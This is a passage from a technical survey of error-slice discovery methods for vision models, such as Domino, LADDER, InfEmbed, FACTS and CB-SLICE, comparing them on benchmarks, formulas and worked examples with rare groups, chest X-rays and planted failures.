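This uses the labeller's confidence, which a yes-or-no tag discards. If many matches with middling scores are wrong, they should lower the error rate there and leave a visible trend. However, a slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by only ten percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 1, and picking the steepest of many windows makes it easier to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about as well and held up under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

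The method was evaluated on GESD, a benchmark built for the purpose from about 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the mistakes of several models and defined 42 failure patterns, half for detection and half for segmentation, the task of marking an object's exact pixels. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the patterns. The score was the share of a slice's ten best-matching objects that belonged to the pattern.

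| Method | Score on detection |
|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.73 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| HiBug, adapted to single objects | 0.31 |
| FACTS, a clustering method adapted from whole images | 0.28 |

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same work, reported 0.73 against 0.31 for the best alternative tested. The lead was so large because the comparison did not yet include HiBug2.

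GH-ESD also returned far fewer results than HiBug2. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% matched a pattern that the experts had defined, and together they covered 90% of the patterns. Of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations, 36% matched, covering 71% of the patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured its own wording.

GESD is also cleaner than real data. The team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer wherever a mistake didn't fit any of the 42 patterns. GESD therefore lacks the scattered mistakes that cause false alarms in practice.

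Most of GH-ESD's performance comes from general knowledge. The hypotheses the language model wrote without seeing any images scored 0.62 alone, while those based on the dataset scored 0.21. This suggests the method is better at finding well-known difficulties, such as hidden or oddly placed objects, than at finding quirks of a particular dataset. General expectations can also mislead the labelling model. In the segmentation test, where the average score was 0.805, GH-ESD scored zero on surfboards lying on land.

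### LADDER and the classifier's own embeddings

HiBug2, the Fraunhofer method and GH-ESD need only the tested model's outputs. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use its internal embeddings as well, so their method requires white-box access. It works in five steps for each class:

1. Train a small network that converts the classifier's internal embeddings into the embedding space of a vision-language model such as CLIP.
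2. Average the converted embeddings of the correctly classified images, and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
3. Search a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences closest to that difference. They should describe things that are common in the images that the classifier gets right.
4. Ask a language model to read these sentences and propose attributes that the classifier may depend on.
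5. Score every image for each attribute, and check whether the error rate is higher on the images with low scores.

The sentences can come from a different dataset than the images. To study pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, whose public release has no radiology reports, Ghosh and colleagues searched reports from MIMIC-CXR, a different hospital collection. Many of the closest sentences mentioned chest drains, which the language model then proposed as an attribute, so LADDER found the chest-drain problem without any drain labels.

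The size of the accuracy gap between cases with and without chest tubes is less certain. The classifier was right on about 98% of pneumothorax cases with tubes and 31% of those without. But LADDER uses the classifier's own embeddings, after converting them, to decide which images have a tube. An image the classifier got wrong may therefore get a low tube score partly because of that error, which would widen the gap. In a separate comparison, Ghosh and colleagues reported 60.3% accuracy for the same kind of classifier on patients without tubes. Labelling tubes by hand in a few hundred X-rays would be a simple way to settle how large the gap is.

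LADDER can also give the language model metadata instead of sentences, and the true values are then available for checking. For a classifier that detects breast cancer in mammograms, this method found a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and other patients. It also found a 10-point gap between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file, which a developer looking only at the images might never have considered.

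### Whether a second model can explain the first

In the CB-SLICE paper, Konforti and colleagues object that descriptions from a second model are unconnected to how the tested model reaches its answers, so the descriptions may point to the wrong cause or repeat the second model's biases. This objection applies less to LADDER because it starts from the classifier's embeddings, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP and the language model can still pass on their own biases.

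A description can be useful without explaining the failure. "The model does badly on black bears near man-made objects" is a claim about error rates that anyone with labelled photos of such bears can test. HiBug2 found this pattern in BLIP, another vision-language model, which tended to misclassify black bears as sloth bears when the picture included something like a zoo fence. A developer could collect more photos of bears behind fences without knowing whether the fence, the lighting in zoos or something else causes the errors. The cause matters more when choosing a repair, because photos of fences won't help if the problem is the lighting.

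This reply works only if the labels used to measure the error are right. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 5% of people in dark clothing and 5% of people in light clothing, but 30% of people in deep shadow. If the labelling model correctly labels 1,000 people as wearing dark clothing, but also gives that label to 300 people in light clothing who are standing in deep shadow, the measured error rate for "dark clothing" is 10.8%. The developer would wrongly blame dark clothing for errors caused by shadow.

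Something like this may have affected the Fraunhofer results. Clothing colour appeared repeatedly among the weaknesses of two pedestrian models, one of them tested on images with many night scenes. In that dataset, CLIP recognised bright clothing on only 30% of the people wearing it, and about a quarter of its "dark clothing" labels were wrong. A person looking at the images could remove this kind of error, but the correction formula can't, because it assumes that labelling mistakes and detection mistakes are unrelated.

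The risk is greatest when the labeller and the tested model share training data or components, because they are more likely to fail on the same images. The extreme case is using CLIP to label the images for a test of CLIP.

### Specialised images

General vision-language models learn mostly from everyday pictures, so they are weaker on images that only specialists can read. Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER's usual sentence search with a version that uses image descriptions written by a vision-language model. On everyday photos, descriptions from LLaVA, a general model, worked about as well as captions. On chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions from two models built for X-rays. They considered the available description models too weak to use for mammograms and skin images.

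A hospital that already has written reports should therefore use them before asking a model to describe the images. Medical models are improving, though. *Meta-CLIP* (2026), trained on scans and their metadata, recognised disease better than the methods it was compared with on four chest X-ray test sets. Labelling attributes is a different task, so a developer would still need to measure how well such a model labels drains or camera views.

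Rules on patient data also limit which models a team can use. Ghosh and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Gemini only through cloud services that met the rules for the MIMIC data, and they ran Llama, an open model, on their own machine. They did not send the data to any model that those rules didn't cover.

### The price in model queries

HiBug2 gets all of an image's tags from a single query, which took about six seconds with GPT-4V, an older model. With 50 queries running at once, the whole procedure takes about half an hour for 10,000 images, so 50,000 would take about two and a half hours. The tags can be reused for any other model tested on the same images, so only the final filtering, which takes seconds, has to run again.

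GH-ESD has to score the images again for every hypothesis, so its cost grows with the number of hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues compared three labelling models on one benchmark:

| Labelling model | Score | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, which compares embeddings as CLIP does | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds, after computing the embeddings |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one graphics processor | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
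| GPT-4o, with ten requests at once | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

If these times are for one hypothesis, testing 102 hypotheses on 50,000 images would take about 14 hours with Qwen and nearly 18 days with GPT-4o, though their scores are almost the same. LADDER kept its total cost to about $28 by using a language model that reads only text.

People still have to check the labels. The Fraunhofer procedure checks 60 images per attribute value, so ten values take 600 checks, or 100 minutes at 10 seconds each. A rare group needs a different approach, since 60 images would include only a handful of its members. In the running example, a person could check all 545 images that the model labelled as in the group in about an hour and a half, compared with 139 hours to label all 50,000 images by hand. This would leave the 45 real members, with about 11 mistakes among them, and make the 25% error rate clear.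 Checking 100 candidate groups this way would take about 150 hours, so the developer would need some way to decide which to check first.

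## A labelled test set and a borrowed embedding

A developer can also search without attributes, by grouping images that look alike and checking which groups contain many mistakes. This requires a held-out labelled set and an embedding, which can come from a general-purpose model such as CLIP. The developer doesn't have to list possible groups in advance, so the search may find some that no one had thought of. But it can only find groups that appear in the test set often enough to form a pattern.

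### How Domino works

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs only black-box access to the classifier. It works in three steps:

1. Convert every image into a CLIP embedding.
2. Sort the images into clusters that look alike and share the same kind of mistake.
3. Find the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches each cluster.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the images as if they came from a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predicted labels. The program alternates between estimating which cluster each image belongs to and adjusting the clusters to fit their images. Its aim is to maximise this sum over all images:

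Σ log [ Σ over clusters: P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(predicted label | cluster)^γ ]

The error weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance. At γ = 0, Domino clusters images by appearance alone. If the prediction "truck" is twice as common in one cluster as in another, γ = 1 doubles the odds that an image with this prediction belongs to the first cluster. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the prediction multiplies those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

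A high γ therefore produces clusters with many mistakes, but the images in them may have little in common, while a low γ produces clusters that look coherent, but the classifier may do well on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the clusters look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few mistakes, so users have to look at the results and run the program again.

Domino normally fits 25 clusters and returns the ones where the proportions of predicted and true labels differ most. If 90% of a cluster's images are minivans but the classifier labels only 60% as minivans, the cluster ranks high. This rule can miss mistakes that cancel out, as when the classifier labels 20 minivans as trucks and 20 trucks as minivans in the same cluster. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one from images that share a true label and a predicted label.

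To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. Without the subtraction, the phrase chosen for a cluster of minivans would often be just "minivan". The phrases come from a prepared list, which for ImageNet photos was "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia.

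In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues apply Domino to a standard classifier that picks out cars among 50,000 photos. The classifier made 155 mistakes, which are hard to make sense of by scrolling through them. Domino returned slices of car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one slice with no obvious common feature. The car-interior slice contained only 15 images, so Domino can find small slices, but the team had raised γ to 40 and the number of clusters to 60 for this run.

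Several of the 155 "mistakes" were cars that ImageNet had labelled as something else. Domino may return a batch of such images as an error slice.

### The Domino benchmark

Nobody knows every group on which a real classifier fails, so it is hard to tell how many a search has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore planted failures of the three kinds described earlier (rare cases, spurious correlations and wrong labels) and checked whether Domino could find them. In one example, they selected 30,000 celebrity photos in which neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. Among people without neckties, the classifier was correct for 99.1% overall, but for only 51.9% of those who wore glasses.

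The 2022 tests of Domino covered 1,235 such settings: 984 with everyday photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Domino identified only 36% of the planted groups, but the earlier methods, which included Spotlight and GEORGE, identified at most 23%. Domino's first-choice phrase was the exact name of the group in 35% of settings.

A much simpler method, grouping images by true label and predicted label, beat Domino on spurious correlations in everyday photos. For example, one group contains all the people without neckties for whom the classifier predicted a necktie. When neckties and glasses are strongly correlated, most people in that group are wearing glasses. This method needs no embedding and almost no computation, so a developer should try it first.

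### Precision-at-10

The benchmark's main score is precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten best-fitting images that belong to the planted group. The earlier tests on hospital records and GESD used the same measure. In the necktie example, all ten images showed a person with glasses and no necktie, so the score was 1.0. Each planted group gets the score of the slice that matches it best.

A score of 0.3 may be no better than chance. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used photos in which each class appeared equally often in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Assigning the photos to slices at random scored between 0.30 and 0.33, because with several random slices to choose from, one will usually contain a few more matches than expected.

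The score also excludes every image after the tenth. Konforti and colleagues reran Domino and HiBug2 on four datasets with known failures and also measured what share of the whole slice belonged to the group.

| Dataset | Domino: top ten | Domino: whole slice | HiBug2: top ten | HiBug2: whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on an unusual background) | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
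| CelebA (e.g. blond men) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MetaShift (cats outdoors, dogs indoors) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. A person looking at the top ten might guess the right group, but the slice's error rate would be a poor estimate of the group's error rate. HiBug2 builds its slices from tags, so its top ten images are about as likely to belong to the group as the rest of the slice.

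### What planted failures leave out

Researchers can only plant a failure in a group that somebody has already labelled, and a search over those labels could have found the same group. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly test whether methods like Domino can find groups that nobody has labelled, which is their main appeal.

A classifier may also have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding one of these doesn't improve a method's score. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested Domino on simulated predictions. For everyday photos, the predictions were right 40% of the time in the planted group and 75% elsewhere, with the other mistakes scattered at random. Scores were often higher on these simulations, but real mistakes are rarely so evenly scattered.

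Planting an error in a group doesn't always make the classifier do worse on it, either. Eyuboglu and colleagues released many of their settings in a public collection called dcbench. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that the classifier did better than average on a number of dcbench's planted groups. There is no reason for a search for errors to return such a group, so they counted only the worst-performing group in each setting.

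### Which embedding to borrow

Domino can't separate images that the embedding places together, so its results depend on which embedding it uses. For trained classifiers on everyday photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between CLIP and BiT, an encoder trained on images alone. Both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own internal embedding. Domino therefore doesn't always need an embedding that includes text to find the groups, but it does need one to describe them.

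CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the team trained medical versions on 89,651 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In the simulated tests, the better version scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. A hospital without reports or a suitable pretrained medical model could still run the search, but with somewhat lower accuracy and no descriptions.

The descriptions can also be misleading. Konforti and colleagues applied Domino's description step to a slice of photos in which a classifier had mistaken women for men, and one of the phrases it returned was "man". CLIP may have picked up the same features that caused the classifier's mistake, but the phrase is a poor guide to what kind of photo to collect.

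### Failure directions

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler model than Domino's clusters. For each class, it fits a flat boundary in CLIP's embedding space that best separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones. The "failure direction" is perpendicular to this boundary, and images further along it more closely resemble the class's typical mistakes. To describe this direction, the method subtracts the embedding of "a photo of a cat" from that of a caption such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", and checks whether the difference points in the failure direction.

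The boundary also provides a check that Domino lacks. If the boundary can't predict mistakes on held-out images, the class probably has no simple failure pattern, at least in CLIP's space.

The method did well at finding planted failures. In one test, Jain and colleagues removed most of the training images of one type from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method then chose among five captions for each class and picked the one for the reduced type in 80% of the classes, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, they trained an age classifier on photos in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the method flagged as likely mistakes.

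The method also needs many mistakes to learn from. A standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, was right 93% of the time. Jain and colleagues thought this left too few mistakes, so they ran their main experiment on a weaker classifier trained on a fifth of the data. A developer with a very accurate model would have to label more test images to find enough mistakes.

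Each class also has only one failure direction, which follows the most prominent pattern. Suppose the example group from earlier, with 50 images and a 25% error rate, belongs to a class of 5,000 images, 260 of which are misclassified. The group accounts for about 12 of those mistakes, so if the other mistakes have anything in common, the boundary will mostly reflect that.

### Manifold compactness

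Yu and colleagues measure directly whether a slice's images belong together. Their program links every image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, then calculates

Compactness = links between images in the slice ÷ number of images in the slice

This is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, so it runs from 0 to 10. "Manifold" refers to the idea that real images lie on a curved surface within the embedding space. A path from neighbour to neighbour stays on that surface, whereas a straight line may cut across it.

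The search looks for a slice with high compactness and many mistakes. It gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × linkᵢⱼ

where linkᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The setting λ balances the two aims, much as γ does in Domino. On photos of people with blond hair, raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the compactness of the slice from 4.85 to 7.99, but the classifier's accuracy on it also rose, from 19.6% to 45.1%. The slice had more in common and contained fewer mistakes.

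Yu and colleagues compared their method with three others on the 886 public dcbench settings. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, clusters a two-dimensional map of the embeddings together with the classifier's confidence. The table shows precision-at-10.

| Method | Spurious correlations | Rare cases | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
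| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

The new method also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence because the method was built to maximise compactness. The precision scores are more convincing because they depend on labels that the search never used.

When no failures were planted, the method returned images of blond men, a group that hair-colour classifiers are known to do badly on. Among people without blond hair, it returned old-fashioned photos of women, a group the dataset doesn't label. Because the method uses the loss instead of the predicted class, it also works for object detection, where it showed that a driving model did poorly on pedestrians and traffic lights at night. The search took 171 seconds on 16,811 images, compared with 26 for Domino, but labelling the images takes much longer than either.

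Its main weakness for rare groups is that the user has to choose the size of the slice. Yu and colleagues set it to 5% of the test set, or 1% if the test set has 5,000 or more images. The program always fills the slice, so it returns 500 images from a test set of 50,000, and the example group can make up at most 10% of those. Setting the size to 0.1% would fix this, but a developer who hasn't found the group doesn't know how big it is.

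### When the test set has too few examples

Better clustering can't make up for missing images. The table shows what a test set of 50,000 images would contain from groups of different sizes, assuming a 25% error rate in each group.

| Group's share of the images | Images in the test set | Expected mistakes | Highest possible precision-at-10 | Images to label to get 50 from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
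| 1% | 500 | 125 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

At 0.01%, the test set holds five images from the group, so precision-at-10 can't exceed 0.5 even if a method puts all five at the top of a slice. The classifier also has a 24% chance of getting all five right, in which case the test set contains no sign of a problem. The compactness score can't help much, because each of the five images has at most four neighbours from its own group and at least six from outside it.

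Labelling 500,000 images at 10 seconds each would take about 1,400 hours, and most of that time would go to images from other groups. The developer could instead use CLIP to search unlabelled photos for the group and label only the matches, but they would have to suspect the group already to know what to search for.

Csurka and colleagues show that Domino can do worse than random slicing even with a few more examples. They fitted it on a test set with 2 to 19 images of each unusual combination, such as plants in water, and scored it on a balanced set with 50 of each. Its precision-at-10 was 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0.30 to 0.33 for random slices. When they fitted it on the balanced set instead, it scored 0.44 to 0.53. A developer whose test set has the same imbalances as the training set, which is common when both come from the same source, may therefore get slices that are less precise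 than random ones.

FACTS, a related clustering method, still scored between 0.53 and 0.59 when fitted on the unbalanced images. Csurka and colleagues think this is because it uses the classifier's probabilities for every class. If most of the mammals in the training set stood among rocks, the classifier may give a plant among rocks a high probability of being a mammal, and that high probability is a sign of the rocks. The probabilities help only when the failure comes from a strong correlation with another class, so they wouldn't help with a group that is simply rare.

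### Confidence in place of labels

Csurka and colleagues also define a task that they call language-based error explainability: finding sentences that describe the images on which a model does badly. They propose a method for it, in several versions, that doesn't need correct labels. It uses the model's own confidence to guess where the mistakes are:

1. Split the images into an "easy" set, on which the model is confident, and a "hard" set, on which it isn't. Leave out those in between.
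2. Cluster each set separately, using embeddings from an open version of CLIP.
3. Pair each hard cluster with the most similar easy cluster.
4. From a prepared list, choose three sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one.

The team tested this on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained on images of European cities in daylight and clear weather. On images from other places and conditions, the method identified night, rain, tunnels and reflections on the road, each of which lowered the model's accuracy on at least one test set. Avoiding manual labelling saves a lot of work here, because labelling every pixel of a street scene takes far longer than choosing one label for a photo.

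The developer has to supply the list of sentences, and the method can't report a cause that isn't on it. Csurka and colleagues wrote 148 sentences about street scenes by hand and had GPT-3.5 generate another list of 1,016. The longer list contained many near-duplicates, such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night", and some sentences that were useless for the task. A third list covered the 74 kinds of object labelled in one dataset. Only five of its sentences described real weaknesses, but the method still returned three for each of 15 hard clusters, and many of these were therefore wrong.

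Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of error. On a set of street scenes in bad weather and at night, the method often chose fog and rain, which affected accuracy by less than the team's threshold. The versions that compare hard and easy clusters missed night-time scenes because the closest easy clusters also contained them. When the team split the images by measured accuracy instead of confidence, these versions found night-time scenes but missed motion blur and road barriers. They found almost the same share of true causes either way, so the labels mainly affected which ones they found.

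Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. A network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may make a confident negative prediction for a patient who has a collapsed lung but no drain. The method would put that patient's X-ray in the easy set, along with those of healthy patients. If enough such X-rays ended up there, the sentence "an X-ray without a chest drain" would describe the easy clusters as well as the hard ones, and the method would reject it.

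Jain and colleagues found a related problem in real X-rays. Their classifier often wrongly detected fluid around the lungs in images taken from front to back, the usual method for patients too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the images without fluid but 55% of the false positives. The failure direction, fitted with correct labels, identified this group more reliably than low confidence did. Labelling only the images on which a model is unsure would therefore save time but miss many important mistakes.

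## Access to the model's internals and training

Domino groups images by their similarity in CLIP's embeddings, which may differ from their similarity in the tested classifier's activations. A person with white-box access can group images by those activations instead. With the classifier's gradients and training data, they can also trace mistakes to the training images that contributed to them. If they control training, they can build a version of the model whose weaknesses are easier to see.

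### Final-layer activations

A neural network processes an image in layers. The last layer before the answer holds a list of numbers for each image, 512 of them in ResNet-18, and images with similar lists tend to get similar answers. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches this space for a region where the classifier does badly. It gives each image a weight:

Weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

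An image at the centre of the spotlight has a weight of 1, and images farther away than 1/√τ have a weight of 0. The program moves the centre and adjusts τ to maximise the weighted average loss:

Σ weightᵢ × lossᵢ ÷ Σ weightᵢ, with Σ weightᵢ ≥ S

The minimum size S keeps the spotlight from shrinking onto the single worst mistake. The search starts with a spotlight covering the whole dataset and narrows it over 5,000 steps, which took less than a minute on one V100, an older data-centre GPU. To find another weak region, the program lowers the loss of the images already covered and searches again.

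On 50,000 ImageNet photos, the first five spotlights showed people at work; tools; green plants; food and people posing; and dogs. Each of these broad themes covers several classes that are hard to tell apart. The results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

The size setting makes narrow themes hard to find. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the images and chose 2% for vision models, because they couldn't see what the images in the smallest spotlights had in common. In the running example, 2% of 50,000 images is 1,000, twenty times the size of the hidden group. A spotlight with all 50 of the group's images and 950 others would have an error rate of about 6%, barely above the overall 5%, so the search would almost certainly return a different set of images.

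*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) uses the same kind of activations to divide each class into clusters. Its method, GEORGE, compresses the activations to a few numbers per image and chooses the number of clusters automatically. Ordinary clustering often missed small clusters, so GEORGE splits the images more finely than necessary, then filters out the splits that look spurious.

They also favor the classifier's own activations because its answer depends only on them. If the classifier does worse on one group than on the rest of the class, the two sets of activations must differ, whereas CLIP's embeddings of the two might not. But this guarantee is weak for moderate failures. With error rates of 25% in the group and 5% outside it, the two sets of activations could still overlap by 80%.

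GEORGE's best result came from a skin cancer classifier with an AUROC of 0.957. GEORGE's clusters separated harmless lesions photographed with a coloured patch, which are very easy to classify, from those without one. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also isolated lesions that had needed a biopsy, although these weren't one of the predefined groups. The classifier's AUROC on the biopsied lesions was only 0.875.

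Clustering can also reveal a problem but understate it. A hair-colour classifier was right on 95.7% of celebrity photos overall but on only 40.3% of those showing blond men. Its accuracy on the worst cluster GEORGE found was 56.7%. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of their photos, but these made up only 14% of the cluster.

GEORGE splits each class into clusters, so it needs enough images in each class. The clustering failed on ImageNet, where d'Eon and colleagues had only 50 test images per class. GEORGE also can't return a group that spans several classes, such as "tools".

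PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also clusters within a class. It compresses the activations to two dimensions, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. A mixture model then forms the clusters. PlaneSpot ranks them by error rate × number of mistakes, which favours large clusters. Even if PlaneSpot isolated the example group perfectly, the group would score 25% × 12.5, or about 3.1, the same as a cluster of 1,250 ordinary images with a 5% error rate.

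Plumb and colleagues tested several methods on networks they had trained to fail on particular combinations of features. The table shows the share of planted failures each method found. A failure counted as found if the method's slices covered at least 80% of it, or 50% for photos.

| Method | Embedding | Artificial images of shapes | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | the classifier's own | 88% | 48% |
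| Spotlight | the classifier's own | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |

On the artificial images, the networks got almost every image in a planted group wrong. By Sohoni and colleagues' argument, the activations must then separate the group almost completely, so this is an easy test for methods that use activations. All the methods did worse when a network had several planted failures, and most did worse on narrowly defined groups.

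The evidence is mixed on whether an embedding borrowed from another model works better than the classifier's own. Borrowed embeddings worked better for Domino. When Sohoni and colleagues switched GEORGE to a borrowed embedding, the share of blond men in the best cluster rose from 14% to 93%, but GEORGE did worse on their other three datasets. Plumb and colleagues think Domino beat Spotlight on photos partly because it uses CLIP, whose training images are more like photos than artificial shapes.

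### Gradients and training data

Two mistakes can look alike and still have different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), therefore group test images by the training images that affected them. Their method, InfEmbed, builds on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if the developer removed one training image and retrained the model:

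Influence = (gradient for the training image) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the test image)

The gradients show how each weight affects the loss. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. In an experiment that used 8.9 million weights, H would have about 79 trillion entries, so the program approximates it from a sample of the training data. It also reduces each image's gradient to 100 numbers, called an influence embedding. The dot product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) estimates the influence of one image on the other. Test images with similar embeddings therefore depend on the training data in similar ways, and a standard clustering program can group them.

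A simplified case shows what ends up together. If the program uses only the last layer and leaves out H, the similarity of two images is

[(true label − prediction) for image 1 · (true label − prediction) for image 2] × [activations 1 · activations 2]

The first factor is large when the classifier makes the same kind of mistake on both images, and the second is large when its activations for the two images are similar. Domino needs the setting γ to balance mistakes against appearance, but here the formula determines the balance.

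InfEmbed did better than Domino in eight of nine comparisons on the Domino benchmark. For rare cases in everyday photos, for example, its precision-at-10 was 0.65, compared with Domino's 0.40. On a version of Plumb and colleagues' artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted failures, while PlaneSpot found 85%. However, 15% of InfEmbed's slices matched no planted failure, about twice PlaneSpot's share.

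InfEmbed can also list a slice's "opponents", the training images that most increased the loss on it. Wang and colleagues tried this on 5,000 ImageNet photos and a classifier with 69% accuracy. They searched for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, and found 25 slices. One slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, which people would be unlikely to group together. Its opponents all showed something like a clock hand, which the team thinks the classifier confused with a snake.

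With these settings, the program would not report the group in the running example. A slice of 25 images has an accuracy of 40% or less only if the model makes at least 15 mistakes on it, and the group is expected to contain 12 or 13 mistakes.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, but left the test images unchanged. InfEmbed found the resulting mistakes, and about 80% of the worst slice's opponents were training images with the added mark. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every training image from that age group had the mark, so the opponents could not show whether the mark or the age group was responsible. A person would have to look at the images and notice the mark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users must still work out which feature matters.

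Running InfEmbed requires the weights, the gradients and at least a sample of the training data, but listing all the opponents takes the full training set. The clustering is almost instant, and most of the computing time goes into approximating H.

### Retraining to exaggerate a weakness

A network can memorise unusual training images without learning to handle others like them. It then makes few mistakes on the training set, even on groups where it will later fail. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training a deliberately cruder model on the same data.

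FACTS trains a network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which limits how complex a rule it can learn. If most training photos of aeroplanes show sky and most photos of chickens show the ground, the network learns something close to "sky means aeroplane" and confidently misclassifies a chicken in the air. To set the penalty, FACTS trains the network at five strengths and keeps the version in which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class. Such variation is a sign that the network handles typical and unusual images very differently.

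The effect was large on photos of six classes where, in each setting, such as grass or water, 95% of the images belonged to one class. The accuracy gap between typical and unusual training images was 0.1 percentage points for a standard network and 23 points with the penalty. Exposing the gap in training images matters for rare groups because a training set is often much larger than a test set. The standard split of the celebrity photos has 1,387 blond men for training and 182 for validation.

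FACTS then clusters the held-out images of each class, using CLIP embeddings and the crude network's scores for all classes. On the same six classes, its precision-at-10 was 0.62, compared with 0.27 for Domino. Clustering with the scores alone reached 0.58, while clustering with CLIP embeddings alone reached 0.38.

In Yenamandra and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on unusual backgrounds, FACTS and Domino both scored 1.0. In Konforti and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, Domino scored 0.53. One likely reason is that Yenamandra and colleagues had 642 test images from one of the failing groups, while Konforti and colleagues had 44 from one group and 155 from the other. The number of examples may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

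FACTS is designed to find only spurious correlations and assumes that no image contains more than one misleading feature. Its clusters also depend on the crude network, so a developer still has to measure the real model's performance on the groups FACTS suggests.

### Models that predict named concepts

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. The first stage uses the image to predict concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "black bill". The second predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user can change one concept by hand and see whether the predicted label changes, which Konforti and colleagues call an intervention.

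Their method, CB-SLICE, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses interventions to find the concepts behind a model's mistakes. For each misclassified image and each concept, it calculates

Score = (1 − c) × change if the concept is set to absent + c × change if it is set to present

where c is the model's own probability that the concept is present. "Change" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new label probabilities are from the old ones and is zero when they are the same.

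Suppose the model classifies a landbird as a waterbird with 90% probability and gives a 60% probability that the bird is medium-sized. In Konforti and colleagues' models, the second stage receives each concept rounded to present or absent. "Medium size" is already rounded to present, so setting it to present changes nothing. If setting it to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, the change is 1.03. The score multiplies this by 0.4, the probability that the bird is not medium-sized, to give 0.41. If the model had given medium size a 99% probability, the score would have been only 0.01. The score is therefore high when a concept affects the answer and the model's prediction of that concept is uncertain. It can miss a concept that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence, a weakness it shares with searches based on low confidence.

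CB-SLICE averages the scores over the mistakes in each class, keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts, and clusters the misclassified images into slices by the model's predictions for those concepts. Each slice comes with keywords, which are the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. The program ranks slices higher when their images are similar and get the same wrong label, and ranks very small slices lower.

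The table compares CB-SLICE with the best of five other methods on the same concept bottleneck models, whose two stages were trained together. Each number is again the share of images that belonged to the known failing group.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE: top ten | Best other: top ten | CB-SLICE: whole slice | Best other: whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 (Domino) | 0.76 | 0.25 (HiBug2) |
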